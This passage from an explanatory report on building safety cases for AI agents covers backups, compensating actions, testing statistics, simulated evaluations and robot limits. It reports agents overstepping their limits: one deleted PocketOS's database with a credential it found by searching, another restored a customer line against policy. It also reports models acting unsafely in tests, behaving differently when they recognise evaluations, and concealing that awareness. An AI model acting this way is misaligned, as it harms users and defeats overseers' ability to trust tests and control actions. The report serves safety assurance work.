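None of the three prototypes could support a claim as strong as the retailer's, which needs recovery to fail at most about once in 3,000 attempts. Cordon's 15 rollbacks are far too few to establish that rate, and they came from only five kinds of failure. The prototypes show that the mechanisms can work on the actions they cover. The retailer would have to measure how often its own version fails and list the actions that version doesn't cover.

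### Compensating actions in sequence

When a task has to make real changes before it finishes, the operator can plan how to offset each one. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method in 1987 and called it a saga. Each step commits immediately and has a compensating action. If the steps are T₁, T₂ and T₃, and T₃ fails, the software runs C₂ to offset T₂, then C₁ to offset T₁.

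Suppose an agent arranges to replace a customer's faulty kettle with a more expensive model:

1. It reserves the new kettle. The compensating action is to release it.
2. It books a courier. The compensating action is to cancel the booking, for a £4 fee.
3. It charges the customer the difference in price, but the card has expired.

The software cancels the courier and releases the kettle. Nobody is left waiting for a delivery that won't come, but the retailer has lost £4. Another customer may also have seen that the kettle was out of stock and bought one elsewhere.

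Sagas can repair effects that restoring a snapshot can't. Yan gives the example of an agent that rents a cloud server and then fails a later check. Restoring the agent's files leaves the server running, so the software also has to take a compensating action, in this case asking the cloud company to shut the server down. The operator therefore has to know the compensating action for every action it permits, and what to do if the compensating action fails.

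The retailer should start with the steps it can undo exactly, continue with those it can only compensate for, and leave irreversible ones until last. *Atomix* (2026) applies a similar rule automatically. Small programs attached to each tool classify its effects, and the system holds back irreversible ones, such as emails, until the work they depend on has settled.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's database and backups in nine seconds. Car rental companies use PocketOS's software to manage bookings and payments. Later reports conflict about whether the data survived, so the best evidence comes from the founder, Jer Crane, and the hosting company, Railway.

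According to Crane, who posts as lifeof_jer, the agent was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which it wrongly assumed belonged only to the test environment. It searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway the delete command. The deletion also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the newer data.

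The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. Because the restored copy of the database was old, it was missing businesses that had recently joined PocketOS, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's credential had access to the customer's entire account. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the agent used an older route that deleted volumes immediately and made the backups appear to be gone. Railway recovered all the data. It also keeps disaster backups at another site, but Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the recovery used them.

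Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer narrower credentials, while Abdelwahab says it did but hadn't made the choice obvious. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Crane's original post therefore accurately described the backups he could see, but the loss wasn't permanent.

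### The television series that an agent probably didn't delete

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. The claim came from unnamed sources, who said the production company had given the agent access to its server (Gil, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, 2026). Euronews treated the agent's role as disputed from the first day (*Did an AI agent delete an entire season*, 2026).

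*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error was to blame and no AI was involved. This is better evidence than the anonymous claim, so the case shouldn't count as an agent failure. TV4's programme director also said that a backup had failed, which would have been just as harmful if an agent had deleted the original. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to cut the series again, and TV4 has postponed it from November to 2027.

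### What recovery requires

The first requirement is a backup that the agent has no authority to delete. PocketOS got its data back because Railway had a copy that the agent's command hadn't destroyed. Keeping several copies with one supplier may not be enough. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google deleted a fund's data even though the fund had copies in more than one region. The fund recovered its data from a backup with another company. In May 2026 Google blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. The retailer should therefore keep at least one copy with a second supplier, under a login that the agent and its harness can't use.

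The retailer also has to rehearse a complete restore, because a backup can exist and still not work. *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* describes how a Railway customer, mycal2, tried repeatedly to restore a database. Railway eventually recovered the data by another method and admitted that "the normal restore was never going to work". A rehearsal should end with staff opening the restored database and finding particular orders in it, which is much stronger evidence than a message that the restore succeeded.

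The retailer's rehearsal should measure recovery time from when the damage happens, including the time it takes to notice the problem, find someone with the right login and check the result. At PocketOS, the technical work took 30 minutes, but customers were without their data for more than a day.

The retailer also needs to know how much recent work a restore would lose. Railway's *Backups* describes daily copies kept for six days, weekly copies kept for 27 days and monthly copies kept for 89 days. If the retailer used this schedule and noticed a missing record on the day it disappeared, the last good copy would be at most a day older than the loss. If the retailer noticed ten days later, every remaining daily copy would date from after the deletion, and the last good weekly copy could be up to a week older than the loss.

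Finally, deletions should become permanent only after a delay. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions by every route, but the protection still has gaps. In *Production Data Loss*, a support thread from May 2026, a customer had lost a live database after replacing a volume. According to the reply, the delay covered deleting a volume but not wiping it. The retailer should test every command that can remove data, including those that overwrite it, and make sure the agent can't shorten the delay.

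A delay of 48 hours is enough when a whole database disappears, because everyone notices. A single missing customer record might go unnoticed until that customer calls. Suppose the retailer has the same chance of noticing a loss each day and takes five days on average. The chance that a loss is still unnoticed after d days is then e^(−d/5). The table below uses this formula in the retailer's earlier calculation, assuming the retailer has already reduced failed restores to 1 in 3,000.

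| Time until the last copy expires | Losses still unnoticed | Retailer's risk over 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 67% | 1,740 in 10,000 |
| 30 days | 0.25% | 8.0 in 10,000 |
| 60 days | 0.0006% | 0.97 in 10,000 |

Only the 60-day period meets the retailer's limit of 1 in 10,000. But it means the retailer holds personal data for longer, including records that customers have asked it to delete. The retailer could handle deletion requests separately, after confirming them with the customer.

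### One schema change from staging to restoration

Changing a database's structure, or schema, uses most of these methods together. Suppose the retailer's customer table has one field for marketing preferences, which can be "email", "post", "both" or blank. The retailer wants to replace it with two yes-or-no fields. The agent isn't allowed to change tables, so it writes a script that a separate program will run.

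The script mistakenly treats an empty preference as "yes" to both, which affects 1,200 of the 40,000 customers. These customers will also receive an email welcoming them to the mailing list.

| Time | What happens | What the retailer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent tests the script on a copy in its sandbox. | Everything, by discarding the copy |
| 9:30 | The separate program adds the new fields to the live table, but the website doesn't use them yet. The outbox holds 1,200 emails. | Everything, by removing the fields and emptying the outbox |
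| 10:00 | An employee approves the change. The website switches to the new fields, and the outbox sends the first 300 emails. | The database change and the 900 unsent emails |
| 10:40 | A customer complains. An employee stops the outbox and switches the website back to the old field. | The database change and the 900 unsent emails |
| 11:00 | The retailer sends a correction to the 300 customers who got the email. | Nothing more, because the 300 have already seen it |

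Before approving the change, the employee checked 50 random records. Since 3% of records were wrong, there was about a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) that the sample would include none of them. Checking one record for each of the old field's four possible values, including empty, would have caught the mistake.

The retailer could have used point-in-time recovery, which DBOS's *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy* describes as restoring a database to its state at a chosen moment. Restoring it to just before 9:30, when the program added the new fields, would have removed the mistake but also erased every order placed in the 70 minutes before the customer complained. Keeping the old field made a much smaller repair possible, though an employee still had to copy into it the choices of six customers who had changed their preferences on the website since 10:00.

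Sending the emails in batches kept 900 of the 1,200 mistakes from reaching anyone, and waiting a day before sending any might have stopped them all. The employee was also sensible to run the repair without the agent's help. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse.

The retailer's top claim is still true, because it hasn't lost any customer records. But 300 people have received an email about a subscription they never requested. If the retailer considers that a serious harm, its safety case needs another claim to cover it.

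### Why irreversible actions justify waiting

Hempel and colleagues base their decision to hold uncertain actions on a principle from a 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. Under this principle, people should postpone an irreversible decision with uncertain consequences for as long as they lose nothing by keeping the option open.

Arrow and Fisher were writing about environmental preservation. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build a dam there next year, but once it builds the dam, it can't get the valley back. By waiting, it can learn more about what the valley is worth before it decides. A comparison of the average costs and benefits of building today leaves out the value of being able to decide later.

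The same reasoning applies to record 4471. Suppose that deleting a true duplicate is worth £5 to the retailer, deleting a real customer costs £200, and 2% of proposed deletions are of real customers. If nobody can restore the record, the expected value of deleting it now is:

0.98 × £5 − 0.02 × £200 = £0.90

This is positive, so a simple calculation favours deletion. Now suppose the retailer waits 30 days, at a cost of 50p for an extra catalogue. In that time, 90% of the real customers place an order or log in, so the retailer learns that it should keep their records. The expected value of waiting is:

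0.98 × £5 − 0.02 × 0.1 × £200 − £0.50 = £4.00

Waiting is worth £3.10 more. If the retailer could reliably restore a wrongly deleted record for £2, deleting immediately would be worth £4.86, which is more than waiting would be worth. So caution should depend on whether an action can be undone as well as on how likely it is to be wrong. Voyager, for example, had little reason to wait because it was revived without penalty.

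Waiting can do irreversible harm too. If the agent delays blocking a stolen card, the thief may spend the money. An agent that controls a moving machine may have no safe way to pause. The principle favours whichever choice leaves more options open, and sometimes that means acting quickly.

Even when waiting is safe, it may not be worth the cost. With these figures, the retailer should wait only if more than about 1 in 360 proposed deletions is wrong. It has to test its agent to find out whether the error rate is that high.

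## How much testing is enough, and do simulated results carry over?

The retailer could measure its agent's error rate on old pairs of records for which staff already know the right answer. If the agent proposes 1,000 deletions and all of them are right, its true error rate may still be above zero, and how far above it could plausibly be depends on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose each proposal is wrong with probability p, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The chance that n proposals in a row are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest value they can't reject satisfies:

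(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the retailer can be 95% confident after 1,000 correct proposals in a row that the error rate is below 3 in 1,000. It would need about 1,080 correct proposals to show that the rate is below 1 in 360, where waiting 30 days before each deletion is no longer worth the cost.

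An agent has to be much better than the target to pass such a test reliably. If its true error rate were exactly 1 in 360, it would get through 1,080 proposals without a mistake only 5% of the time. At 1 in 3,600, it would still fail about a quarter of the time. If the agent made one mistake, the retailer would need about 1,700 proposals, instead of 1,080, to support the same claim.

Even a low error rate adds up over many actions. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing damage, the chance of at least one damaging error is about 26% over a single task with 300 tool calls and about 63% over 1,000 actions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

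### Can the retailer test its whole claim?

The retailer claims that the chance of an unrecoverable loss is below 1 in 10,000 over 13 weeks, in which the agent takes 26,000 actions. If it had only test runs to support this, it would have to show that the risk per action is below:

0.0001 / 26,000 ≈ 0.000000004, or about 4 in a billion

By the rule of three, that takes roughly 780 million actions without a loss. At 2,000 actions a week, the test would last 7,500 years. A simulator could run much faster, but at a penny an action it would cost £7.8 million, and the retailer would still need 780 million realistic situations to test.

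Splitting the claim among several safeguards, as the retailer did earlier, makes the testing manageable:

| What the retailer tests | Highest acceptable rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable losses, with no separate evidence for the safeguards | 4 in a billion actions | 780 million actions |
| Destructive proposals by the agent | 1 in 10,000 actions | 30,000 actions |
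| Failed restores | 1 in 3,000 restores | 9,000 restores |
| Destructive proposals that the reviewer misses | 11% | 26 fake proposals |

If the safeguards fail independently, passing the last three tests would put the risk just below the limit. But each result has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the retailer could be only 85% confident that all three are right. To be 95% confident of all three, it would need about a third more trials in each test.

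Checking permissions and containment takes even fewer trials. Inspecting the access rules for the backups and trying to delete one with the agent's credential gives better evidence that the agent can't delete them than millions of uneventful actions do. A safety case for a rare harm therefore has to rest mainly on permissions, containment and recovery, so that tests of the model need to support only a modest claim.

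### The precedent of self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars faced the same problem a decade ago. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they did no worse than the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years. By 2016, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

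Even a good car is unlikely to have a perfect record over that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, and safer cars would have to be driven even further.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car's injury rate is as low as that of human drivers. The retailer can also measure more common harms, such as wrong addresses, but these help predict rarer harms only if the causes are similar. An agent may get an address wrong because it misread a ticket, but lose the backups because someone left a password in an old file.

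The result also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. At that level, the retailer's 780 million actions would fall to 180 million, though the agent would be no safer.

### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three applies only if the trials are independent and involve the same agent doing the same kind of work as in live use. Tests of agents often don't meet these conditions.

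Mistakes can be correlated. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) studied 456 recorded runs in which an agent served simulated customers of a phone company. In every run, the agent followed a rule limiting it to one tool call per message. Treating the runs as independent would put the rate of violations below 0.66%. But the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and an agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again. Counting each task once raises the upper bound to 2.6%. Similarly, if the retailer reaches 30,000 test actions by repeating 300 of them 100 times each, it may have shown only that the error rate is below 1%.

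An attacker can rewrite a malicious ticket until it works and then send it every day. A test in which 300 standard attacks fail is therefore weak evidence about a determined attacker. The rule of three gives no upper bound on that attacker's success rate, because it assumes that the tested attacks are a random sample of the ones the agent will face.

The retailer also has to restart the count if it changes the model. It would need 15 weeks to collect 30,000 live actions, and its supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

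Finally, the test may leave out the difficult cases. Suppose 1% of the retailer's records came from a badly formatted spreadsheet, and the agent proposes a destructive action for one in 50 of them. Those records alone would produce two destructive proposals per 10,000 actions, twice the limit, but a test on clean records would miss them.

### How simulated tests work

A simulated workplace lets an agent make dangerous mistakes without harming anyone. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes a system that builds one automatically:

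1. The system writes a scenario and lists the tools it needs. Some are safe, some would cross a boundary, and some could do serious damage afterwards.
2. The agent receives descriptions of the tools, as it would in real work.
3. When the agent calls a tool, the simulator updates a temporary record and returns an invented reply. It doesn't contact any real service.
4. The system collects evidence of what the agent did, so that it can judge whether the agent acted safely.

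A language model can also simulate the tools. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), ToolEmu, an early example, used GPT-4 in 2024 to simulate 311 tools. This took about 15 minutes, compared with eight hours for a real sandbox. However, people who reviewed the failures it found judged only 68.8% to be real risks.

Testers can check a simulator against the tools it imitates. *MCP-Persona* (2026) took 50 real interactions with Lark, a workplace app, recreated the conditions before each one, and compared the simulated replies with the real ones. Simulated tools based only on the documentation gave generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. This difference could change a test's result, because agents often use the error to decide what to do next.

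### What simulated tests found in 2026

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,249 situations. It cut recorded tasks short at a risky decision and asked each model for the next step. In one task, a user asks for a computer to be shut down at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original version and an intensive-care monitor in an altered one.

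When there was a safe way to do what the user asked, the most capable models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases. When there was no safe way, they did so in 27–40% of cases, because they often went ahead instead of refusing or suggesting an alternative. The other general-purpose models, which anyone can download and run, acted unsafely in 12–22% of cases when there was a safe way and 58–83% when there wasn't.

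Shang and colleagues also removed any chance to review an action before it took effect. In 45 of the 86 cases where a model had originally acted safely, it then acted unsafely. In one of these scenarios, the user gave advance approval to share customers' personal data and then became unavailable. The retailer should therefore test its agent under the conditions of both an overnight run and a staffed office.

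Models judged these results, and their safety judgments matched people's in 79% of a sample of 84. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, but the error is still large enough that the exact rates are less reliable than the comparisons. All the scenarios were designed to be risky, so the rates don't predict how often an agent will act unsafely in ordinary use.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but how much it shows depends on the number of trials. If there were 100 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

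*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from simulations of everyday tasks. The retailer is making a much narrower claim, so everyday tasks are the right ones to test, provided the agent behaves the same way in live use as in the simulation.

### Do simulated results match real ones?

OpenAI has tested whether simulated results carry over to live use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers measured the same misbehaviour in live use.

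Over three releases, the predicted and real rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed substantially, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts, counting only the kinds of misbehaviour that both covered. But for GPT-5.4 the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many rates had hardly changed.

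The worst prediction was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live system, which engineers may be able to fix. If the retailer's estimate of the rate of destructive proposals were too low by the same factor, its risk would be about 20 in 10,000 rather than just under 1 in 10,000.

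Most of this evidence comes from single replies in a chat. Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed. For OpenAI's own coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a model to imitate the tools. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. When another model was shown pairs of real and simulated runs and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without the extra information, it did so only 11.6% of the time.

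Replay can't reveal failures too rare to appear in the sample. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

Results for the same task can also change greatly with its format. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models the same 11 hazards in six formats, ranging from a chat question to control of a simulated robot arm. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the robot arm. The increase came from the three open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rate rose from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase.

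In one task, a user asks the robot to move a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The models chose the toy box in four of 240 tests where they gave a single answer, but in 69 of 120 tests where they controlled the robot step by step. A model's answer about what it would do with two similar customer records is therefore poor evidence of what it will do with the retailer's tools. The retailer should test the agent in its actual harness, with a copy of the database.

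### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". The model labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to the rate for real ones.

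*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. Li and colleagues caution that, because the models were asked to identify tests, the results don't show whether models notice they are being tested, or act on it, when they aren't asked.

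Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect when open-weight models mentioned a test in their reasoning. Aranguri and Bloom found that open-weight models that did so tended to behave more safely, and that this awareness itself made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In Alt's robot tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of cases when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. In one run, it reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that the testers probably wanted it to follow the instruction, then poured bleach into acid.

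Whether simulated results carry over may depend on the model and on what researchers measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that, in experiments on 37 open models, awareness of tests consisted of at least three weakly related traits. Anthropic's researchers suppressed awareness of tests inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the model more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).

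Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching their reasoning for such mentions isn't enough to detect this awareness. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of tests and didn't always put it into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models can behave more safely in tests after learning about evaluations in training, even if they never mention the evaluations. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

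Even a modest effect would matter to the retailer. If its agent proposed destructive actions 1.6 times as often in live use as in tests, the difference Alt found for DeepSeek, a risk just under 1 in 10,000 would become about 1.5 in 10,000. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the higher risk, because the agent would recognise those too. Models can also behave worse when they think they are in a test, as when some attacked real systems that they took for simulations.

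The retailer can reduce the problem by building tests from real tickets and measuring how often the agent identifies them as tests. It should also rely as much as possible on safeguards such as restricted logins, which work the same way whether or not the agent identifies a situation as a test.

### What can recorded runs prove?

A test or trial produces a record of everything the agent did, and a score based only on the final result leaves out most of it. In Huang's phone company runs, one agent read that a customer's contract had ended and restored the line anyway, against policy. The benchmark counted the run as a success because the task only required the agent to transfer the customer to a person, which it had done.

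Huang therefore applied several checks to the same 456 runs:

| Check added | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Wrong final result | 231 |
| Rule checker | Breaches of company policy | 391 |
| Support checker | Actions that the agent's own information doesn't justify | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | Patterns that resemble earlier failures | 407 |

The support checker found a run in which the agent twice read that a customer had plenty of data left, told the customer so, and then sold them a $2 top-up, which no policy rule prohibited. The monitor added little because it had learned from the benchmark's scores and so missed the same kinds of failures. It caught none of the 30 runs in which an agent restored a line whose contract had ended.

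The runs came from a 2025 model, and Huang used simple versions of the checks, so the counts say little about current agents. The more useful part is the framework for combining evidence. It keeps a ledger of requirements and marks each one as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. It also separates four kinds of evidence:

- an exact guarantee, such as a gate that always blocks a forbidden call
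- a count of failures on a named set of tests
- an upper or lower limit on the risk in a stated kind of use
- a description, such as the average length of a run.

Seven of the 20 policy rules had no violations in the recorded runs, which shows only that the agent followed those rules in those tests. To put a limit on the risk in live use, the company would also need evidence that the tests resemble live work. A gate would have blocked all 30 forbidden restorations, but that guarantee applies only to a system with the gate installed. The company also can't assume that the 49 unflagged runs were safe, because the checks didn't cover every possible failure.

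For the retailer, such a ledger would show gaps that a single score would hide. It might list "no merge without approval" as an exact guarantee, "at most one destructive proposal in 10,000 actions" as supported by a count on replayed tickets, and "staff notice a missing record before the last backup expires" as having no evidence.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Some of this evidence can come only from live work, so the retailer should increase the agent's authority gradually. In the table below, the live trial covers 5% of the agent's normal workload. The numbers are based on the assumption that the agent's actions are independent of each other and that it proposes no destructive ones.

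| Stage | What the agent does | What a clean result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Repeats 30,000 past decisions on a copy of the database | At most 1 destructive proposal in 10,000 actions on past work | Whether current work is similar, and how customers would respond |
| Read-only running beside staff | Reads live records and makes 26,000 proposals over 13 weeks, while staff do the work | At most 1 in 8,700 on current work | What happens when one of its actions affects the next |
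| Limited live use | Takes 1,300 real actions over 13 weeks, with review | At most 1 in 430, and some evidence that approvals, alarms and restores work together | Rare failures, and problems that appear only at full volume |
| Wider authority | Does all the routine work, 104,000 actions a year | At most 1 in 35,000 after a year | Very rare failures, and the effects of any later change |

The limited live trial gives the weakest statistical evidence about the agent, but it is the first stage that tests the whole system, including the staff who support the agent. During replay, nobody has to answer an alarm at 3 am or restore a record while a customer waits. During the live trial, the retailer could delete a few test records to find out whether staff notice and recover them.

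A later stage doesn't replace the evidence from an earlier one. If the retailer changes the model, it should replay past tickets before giving the new version access to live records. It should also decide in advance which results would return the agent to an earlier stage, because managers who have already reduced their staff may be tempted to excuse a failure.

Companies don't yet seem to collect stronger evidence as they give agents more authority. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that run computer networks and cloud services. It describes four increasing levels of authority: assistants that only read information, agents that diagnose faults with tools, agents that propose changes or make limited ones, and agents that make changes continuously and check the results themselves.

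Of the 13 operational systems identified, eight had read-only access. The other five could propose or make limited changes, but researchers had evaluated four of these only in controlled settings. None of the evaluations covered the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back, though companies may have done such tests without publishing them. The evidence was weakest for the systems that could do the most damage, although 13 systems is a small sample.

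Bilal and colleagues propose an "assurance contract" for each level of authority. Each contract states which tools the agent may use, what evidence it must collect, which independent checks it must pass, how much it may do, and how operators will introduce and reverse its changes. The retailer could write one for each stage in its table. The contract for limited live use might allow address corrections only after 9,000 successful restores, and allow merges only after the reviewer has caught 26 fake proposals in a row.

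A year of live use at full volume can't prove the retailer's top claim, since 104,000 actions is a tiny fraction of 780 million, but it could disprove it. If the claim were true, the chance of an unrecoverable loss in that year would be only about 1 in 2,500. If such a loss happened, the retailer should assume its estimate was wrong and return the agent to read-only work until it had found out why.

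## What changes when the agent controls a machine?

If the retailer's database agent deletes the wrong record, the retailer can usually restore it. Suppose the retailer also has an agent that drives a 200-kilogram robot around its warehouse to fetch boxes. If the robot breaks someone's foot, the retailer cannot undo the injury. The Voyager paper acknowledges this difference when it says that physical robots would need extra safety constraints.

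### Why rollback is no longer the main defence

A database can hold back a change until it is committed, but a robot's movements take effect as they happen. The nearest substitute for staging is to simulate a movement first, which helps only if the simulator has the right weights, friction and positions. Some physical damage has a compensating action, such as replacing a crushed parcel, but an injury may have none.

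Machines can also do harm after their software stops. A moving robot has momentum, a raised pallet can fall, and an oven stays hot long after someone cuts the power. The safety case therefore has to rest mainly on keeping the machine out of dangerous states and on limiting its speed, heat and force so that a mistake does less damage.

### The minimal risk condition

Stopping a machine in response to a fault can be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that an immediate stop can cause harm if a robot is balancing, carrying a load or supporting a person. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash behind it.

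Engineers therefore plan a minimal risk condition, the safest state a machine can reach after a failure. For vehicles, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. The table gives two vehicle examples from BSI and three invented examples for a robot arm.

| Machine and problem | Minimal risk condition |
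|---|---|
| Car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault | Stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on |
| Slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor | Stopped immediately |
| Robot arm with an empty gripper and a failed camera | Stopped with its brakes on |
| Robot arm holding a pan of hot oil, with a failed camera | Pan on a stand at a known position, gripper open, arm withdrawn |
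| Robot arm pressing someone's hand against a table | Backed away a few centimetres, then stopped |

BSI's first version of the definition, in January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised", but later versions require only that the vehicle reduce the risk. A car that stops in a live traffic lane has probably reduced its risk compared with driving on blind, even if there was an empty lay-by 50 metres ahead. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticised another widely used definition, from the engineering body SAE, as ambiguous. Draft United Nations guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises accepts several end states, including stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. A safety case should therefore state which end state the machine will aim for after each kind of fault.

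The machine must also be able to reach a safe state. A robot that starts a lift with 2% of its battery left may not have enough power to put the load down, so the harness should check that the robot has enough power for a safe recovery before it allows the task.

### A simple controller that can overrule the model

Nobody can currently prove that a large learned model will always choose a safe movement. Engineers can prove much more about a simple controller that only brakes, so they can let the learned model drive and give the simple controller the power to overrule it. This arrangement is often called a Simplex architecture. In the retailer's warehouse, it might work like this:

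1. Engineers calculate the safe set, which contains every combination of speed, load and clear distance from which the brakes can stop the robot in time.
2. The learned model proposes a movement.
3. A monitor predicts what state the robot would be in a fiftieth of a second later if it made that movement.
4. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the robot makes the movement. If not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

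The proof depends on the brakes, the floor, the load and the sensors, but not on how the model chooses its movements, so the retailer could replace the model without repeating the proof. If the monitor and the model use the same camera to view the aisle, a dirty lens could obscure the view for both.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that force limits, collision reflexes and brakes work independently of the model, which shouldn't be able to override them directly. They should also keep working if the robot loses its network connection. Some protection needs no software. For example, a clutch that slips under too much force limits how hard an arm can push, whatever command the arm receives.

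A verified controller can prevent only the dangers its engineers described. It can stop an arm from swinging a knife too fast, but it would probably let the arm lower the knife gently into a child's toy box, as models did in Alt's tests. The retailer would need separate rules about which objects may go where.

### How to set limits on speed, distance and force

To set a speed limit, the retailer has to work out how much clear floor the robot needs in front of it. Let v be the robot's speed, t the delay before the brakes act, a the rate at which they slow it, and w the speed of a person walking towards it. The distance is:

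d = vt + v²/2a + w(t + v/a)

The robot travels vt before the brakes act and v²/2a while braking. The rest is the distance the person walks before the robot stops. Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second, the brakes act after half a second and slow it by 1 metre per second every second, and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second:

d = 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 metres

The result changes a great deal with the conditions:

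| Condition | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 7 m |
| Half the speed | 3.4 m |
| A heavy load that halves the braking rate | 12.2 m |
| A language model that takes three seconds to notice the person and brake | 16 m |

The last row shows why a fast local controller should do the braking. The retailer should also use the longest delay it expects, because a system that usually reacts in half a second may occasionally take two. If a corner limits the robot's view to 5 metres, its speed limit there should be just under 1.5 metres per second, and lower still to allow for sensor errors.

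Another common measure is time to collision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines it as the time left before a crash if nobody changes speed. For two things moving directly towards each other, it is the gap divided by their combined speed. The robot and the person approach each other at 3.6 metres per second, so if the robot waited until 1.5 seconds before collision to brake, they would be 5.4 metres apart, which is too late because the robot needs 7 metres.

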